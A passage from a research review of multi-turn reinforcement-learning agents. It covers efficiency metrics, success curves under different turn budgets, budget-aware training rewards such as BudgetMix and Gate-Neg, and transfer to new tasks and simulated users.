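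## Do the learned habits survive a different budget, task or user?

Developers usually test an agent with the same turn cap and simulated user it trained with. In actual use, the cap may differ, the task may be new, and the users are people. Several groups have therefore changed one of these conditions after training. To compare the results, they need a measure of efficiency that an agent can't improve by giving up.

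### Measuring efficiency

The average number of turns in successful episodes is a poor measure, because it falls when an agent stops solving hard tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard, with a cap of 20 turns. Agent A solves every easy task on turn 4 and 40 of the hard ones on turn 16, and runs out of turns on the other 10. Agent B solves every easy task on turn 5 and gives up on every hard one on turn 2.

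| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Average turns, successes only | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| Average turns, all episodes | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Average turns, counting each failure as 20 | 10.4 | 12.5 |

Agent B takes more turns than agent A on every task it solves, yet its successes take about half as many turns on average. Including failures makes agent B look even better, because it quits early when it fails. Counting each failure as 20 turns puts agent A ahead.

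A curve of success against the number of turns allowed is more informative. Let S(t) be the share of tasks that an agent solves within t turns. Agent A leads at a limit of 4 turns, the two tie from 5 to 15, and agent A leads again from 16. The corrected average also follows from the curve, since with a cap of N turns it equals

N − [S(1) + S(2) + … + S(N − 1)]

If two agents' curves cross, which agent is better depends on the limit, and a single average can't show that. An evaluator can draw the curve from one set of full-length episodes or rerun the test at each limit. The two methods can give different results if the agent knows the limit and plans for it.

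### More or fewer turns than in training

Auzina and colleagues trained their Twenty Questions models with 20 turns and then allowed them up to 50. Delta-Belief-RL, which rewards questions that raise the model's belief in the right word, benefited more from the extra turns than standard GRPO did. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its lead grew from about 9 percentage points at 20 turns to 26 at 50.

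One possible reason is that the GRPO model was slower to stop repeating questions during training. Listing examples may also have helped, since any mention of the secret word wins, and 30 extra turns with three examples per question cover 90 more words.

Kalyan and Andrews changed the limit in the other direction, and only at test time. They made their legal search model answer after a set number of turns, from 1 to 10, by starting the answer for it. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model stopped improving after 6 turns, while the trained version kept improving up to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the trained model with fewer than 5 turns and worse with more. Their overall accuracies, 85% for the trained model and 78% for Gemini, don't show this reversal. It isn't clear whether the prompt stated each new limit. If it didn't, the low scores at short limits are partly due to the test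 interrupting searches.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* reports a similar pattern on four kinds of task: crossing a grid (FrozenLake), writing code (DeepCoder-MT), calling software functions (BFCL) and querying a database (InterCode-SQL). The table gives the share of tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. "Varied" refers to BudgetMix, which trains with many different limits.

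| Task and full turn limit | Quarter of the limit: untrained / GRPO / varied | Full limit: untrained / GRPO / varied |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 70 | 30.3% / 28.7% / 37.6% | 61.6% / 72.4% / 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 10 | 34.0% / 29.2% / 38.1% | 48.3% / 59.0% / 61.2% |
| BFCL, 24 | 3.0% / 2.5% / 8.5% | 26.4% / 30.2% / 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL, 10 | 23.1% / 23.1% / 28.9% | 33.5% / 46.0% / 47.5% |

Ordinary GRPO improved performance on every task at the full limit, but it didn't help on any task at a quarter of that limit. At the shorter limit, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO did worse than the untrained model on all four tasks, with a gap of 11 points on DeepCoder-MT.

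A second experiment suggests this is because training mainly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes turns. The trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter models chose actions from the same positions in FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT, the two tasks where a program could score single actions. The trained model's actions were better in only 43% of FrozenLake positions and 47% of DeepCoder-MT positions. When the experimenters inserted a mistake just beforehand, these shares rose to 66% and 67%.

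BudgetMix sets a random turn limit for each group of rollouts, from 10% to 100% of the full number of turns. The prompt states the total and remaining turns, and an agent that doesn't finish in time earns no reward. Averaged over three training algorithms and both model sizes, this method raised the success rate by 7.5 percentage points when agents had a quarter of the full number of turns and by about 1.3 points when they had all of them. Training only under a tight limit can prevent learning, but with BudgetMix the agent could still succeed in the groups with longer limits.

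### Knowing how much budget remains

A simpler approach is to tell the agent its budget without further training. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that more tool calls alone don't improve web search agents' results, but that the agents use a larger budget well if they get continuous information about it.

However, models are poor at estimating how much of a budget they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete episodes by five large models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It then replayed each episode to the same model and asked it at every turn to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or to declare success impossible. The budgets covered tokens in three environments, and money, time and storage space in a simulated warehouse.

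In all four environments, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In episodes that ended in failure, they still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and predicted failure only in the last 20%. A model that was good at the task wasn't necessarily good at estimating. On a search task, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 76%, but only 23% of its estimated ranges contained the amount actually needed, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

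These warnings came late, but stopping an episode once the model declared success impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failures. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models gave their estimates separately from doing the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would act on them.

### Training one agent to follow a stated budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to do both. They used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Each training episode had one of six budgets, and the prompt stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. They trained separate models for budgets of steps, tokens and calls to the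 apps.

This information alone helped little. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained models finished only 19% and 37% of tasks in time. Training with a reward for success alone helped, but the agent then used about the same number of steps whatever its budget. When the reward also depended on the budget, agents learned to adjust how many steps they used.

Lamb and colleagues compared ten such rewards. One of the simplest, Gate, gives 1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else. Gate-Neg is the same except that it gives −1 whenever the agent goes over budget, even if it succeeds. If an agent that continues has a probability p of succeeding within budget and q of going over, continuing earns p on average under Gate and p − q under Gate-Neg, while stopping earns 0 under both. Under Gate-Neg, the agent therefore does best to quit whenever it is more likely to go over budget than to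 succeed within it.

The results fit this calculation. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but its rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate. An agent that quits at once always stays within budget, so the rate of staying within budget is as misleading on its own as the average number of turns.

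The reward that combined a learned penalty for exceeding the budget with a penalty that grew with the size of the excess had the smallest average gap, 2.9 points. Ending training episodes at the budget had a gap of 7.6 points, although it gives the same reward as Gate. Under Gate, the agent can continue past its budget, so training can also discourage what it does after that point.

Part of the saving came from making more calls in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, three of the agents trained on budget-dependent rewards made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget, although its prompt gave the same advice to combine calls. A user who cares about the number of calls would therefore gain less from a step budget.

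The better agents also adjusted to budgets not seen in training, to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, and to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks with different tools. But ASTRA agents also act by writing Python code, so this was a smaller change than moving to conversation would be. Lamb and colleagues appear to have trained each version only once, which makes small differences between rewards uncertain.

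### New tasks

Auzina and colleagues tested their Twenty Questions agents on four other tasks without further training. The table gives Delta-Belief-RL's lead over GRPO, in percentage points, for single attempts at three of those tasks.

| Task | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder Mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |

In the fourth, user personalisation, the agent asks about a user's preferences before answering a request. A score from 1 to 10 measures how well the answer suits the user, and Delta-Belief-RL improved on existing methods by up to 15%.

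The leads suggest that the agents learned something more general than how to find words. Transfer is most plausible for Guess My City, which closely resembles Twenty Questions. Auzina and colleagues point out that even the model with only a warm-up did well there.

The Murder Mystery results are harder to interpret. With at most five suspects per case, an agent that accuses one at random in each of eight attempts has at least an 83% chance of being right at least once. All the 4-billion-parameter models did well over eight attempts, so the table reports single-attempt results. But a single attempt still allows several accusations, so some of the 28.5-point lead could come from accusing suspects more readily.

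In a published customer-service game, a car vibrates when idling because of a worn engine mount. The Delta-Belief-RL agent asked about parts of the engine and found the fault on turn 10. The GRPO agent spent almost all of its 20 turns guessing the make and model and failed. The simulated customer made this worse by calling the car a Honda, then a Toyota Corolla, then a Honda again. A real customer would probably have identified the car in one answer.

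### New users

Auzina and colleagues also replaced the model that answers the questions in Twenty Questions. The table shows the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agent.

| Answering model | Warm-up only | Delta-Belief-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, used in training | 13.34% | 35.65% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.49% | 31.18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.48% | 37.64% |

The trained agent won far more often than the warm-up model with every answerer, and the Delta-Belief-RL paper describes the success rates as robust. But the agent's lead shrank from 22 percentage points to 14 with Qwen3-235B, because the warm-up model improved while the trained agent got worse. Some of what the agent learned may therefore have depended on how the training simulator answers. The researchers also switched off some automatic checks when they changed the answerer, which could have affected the results. They didn't include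 the GRPO agent in this test, so it's unknown whether Delta-Belief-RL's lead over GRPO would hold with a new answerer.

Kong and colleagues trained their InfoPO agents with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user, then tested them with the stronger GPT-4.1 in that role. The 7-billion-parameter agent's average score rose from 0.173 to 0.215 on the customer-service benchmark TAU2-Bench, and from 0.480 to 0.502 in collaborative programming. The simulated user also operates tools in TAU2-Bench, so its mistakes probably caused some of the earlier failures. Giving GPT-4o-mini better instructions raised the TAU2-Bench score to 0.203, which is most of the improvement seen with GPT-4.1.

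Replacing one language model with another is a weak test of how an agent will do with people. Neither Auzina and colleagues nor Kong and colleagues report trials with human users. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' 2018 Twenty Questions player, which wasn't a language model. It won far fewer games against real people, who sometimes gave wrong answers, than against its simulated user.

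People also lose patience, while a simulated user normally keeps answering until the turn cap. We can roughly estimate the effect from the success curve. If 5% of the remaining users leave after each turn, the probability that a user is still there on turn t is 0.95^(t − 1). Multiplying the successes on each turn by this probability would lower agent A's success rate in the earlier example from 90% to 61%, and agent B's from 50% to 41%. This assumes users leave at the same rate whatever the agent asks, but pointless or repeated questions would probably drive more of them away.
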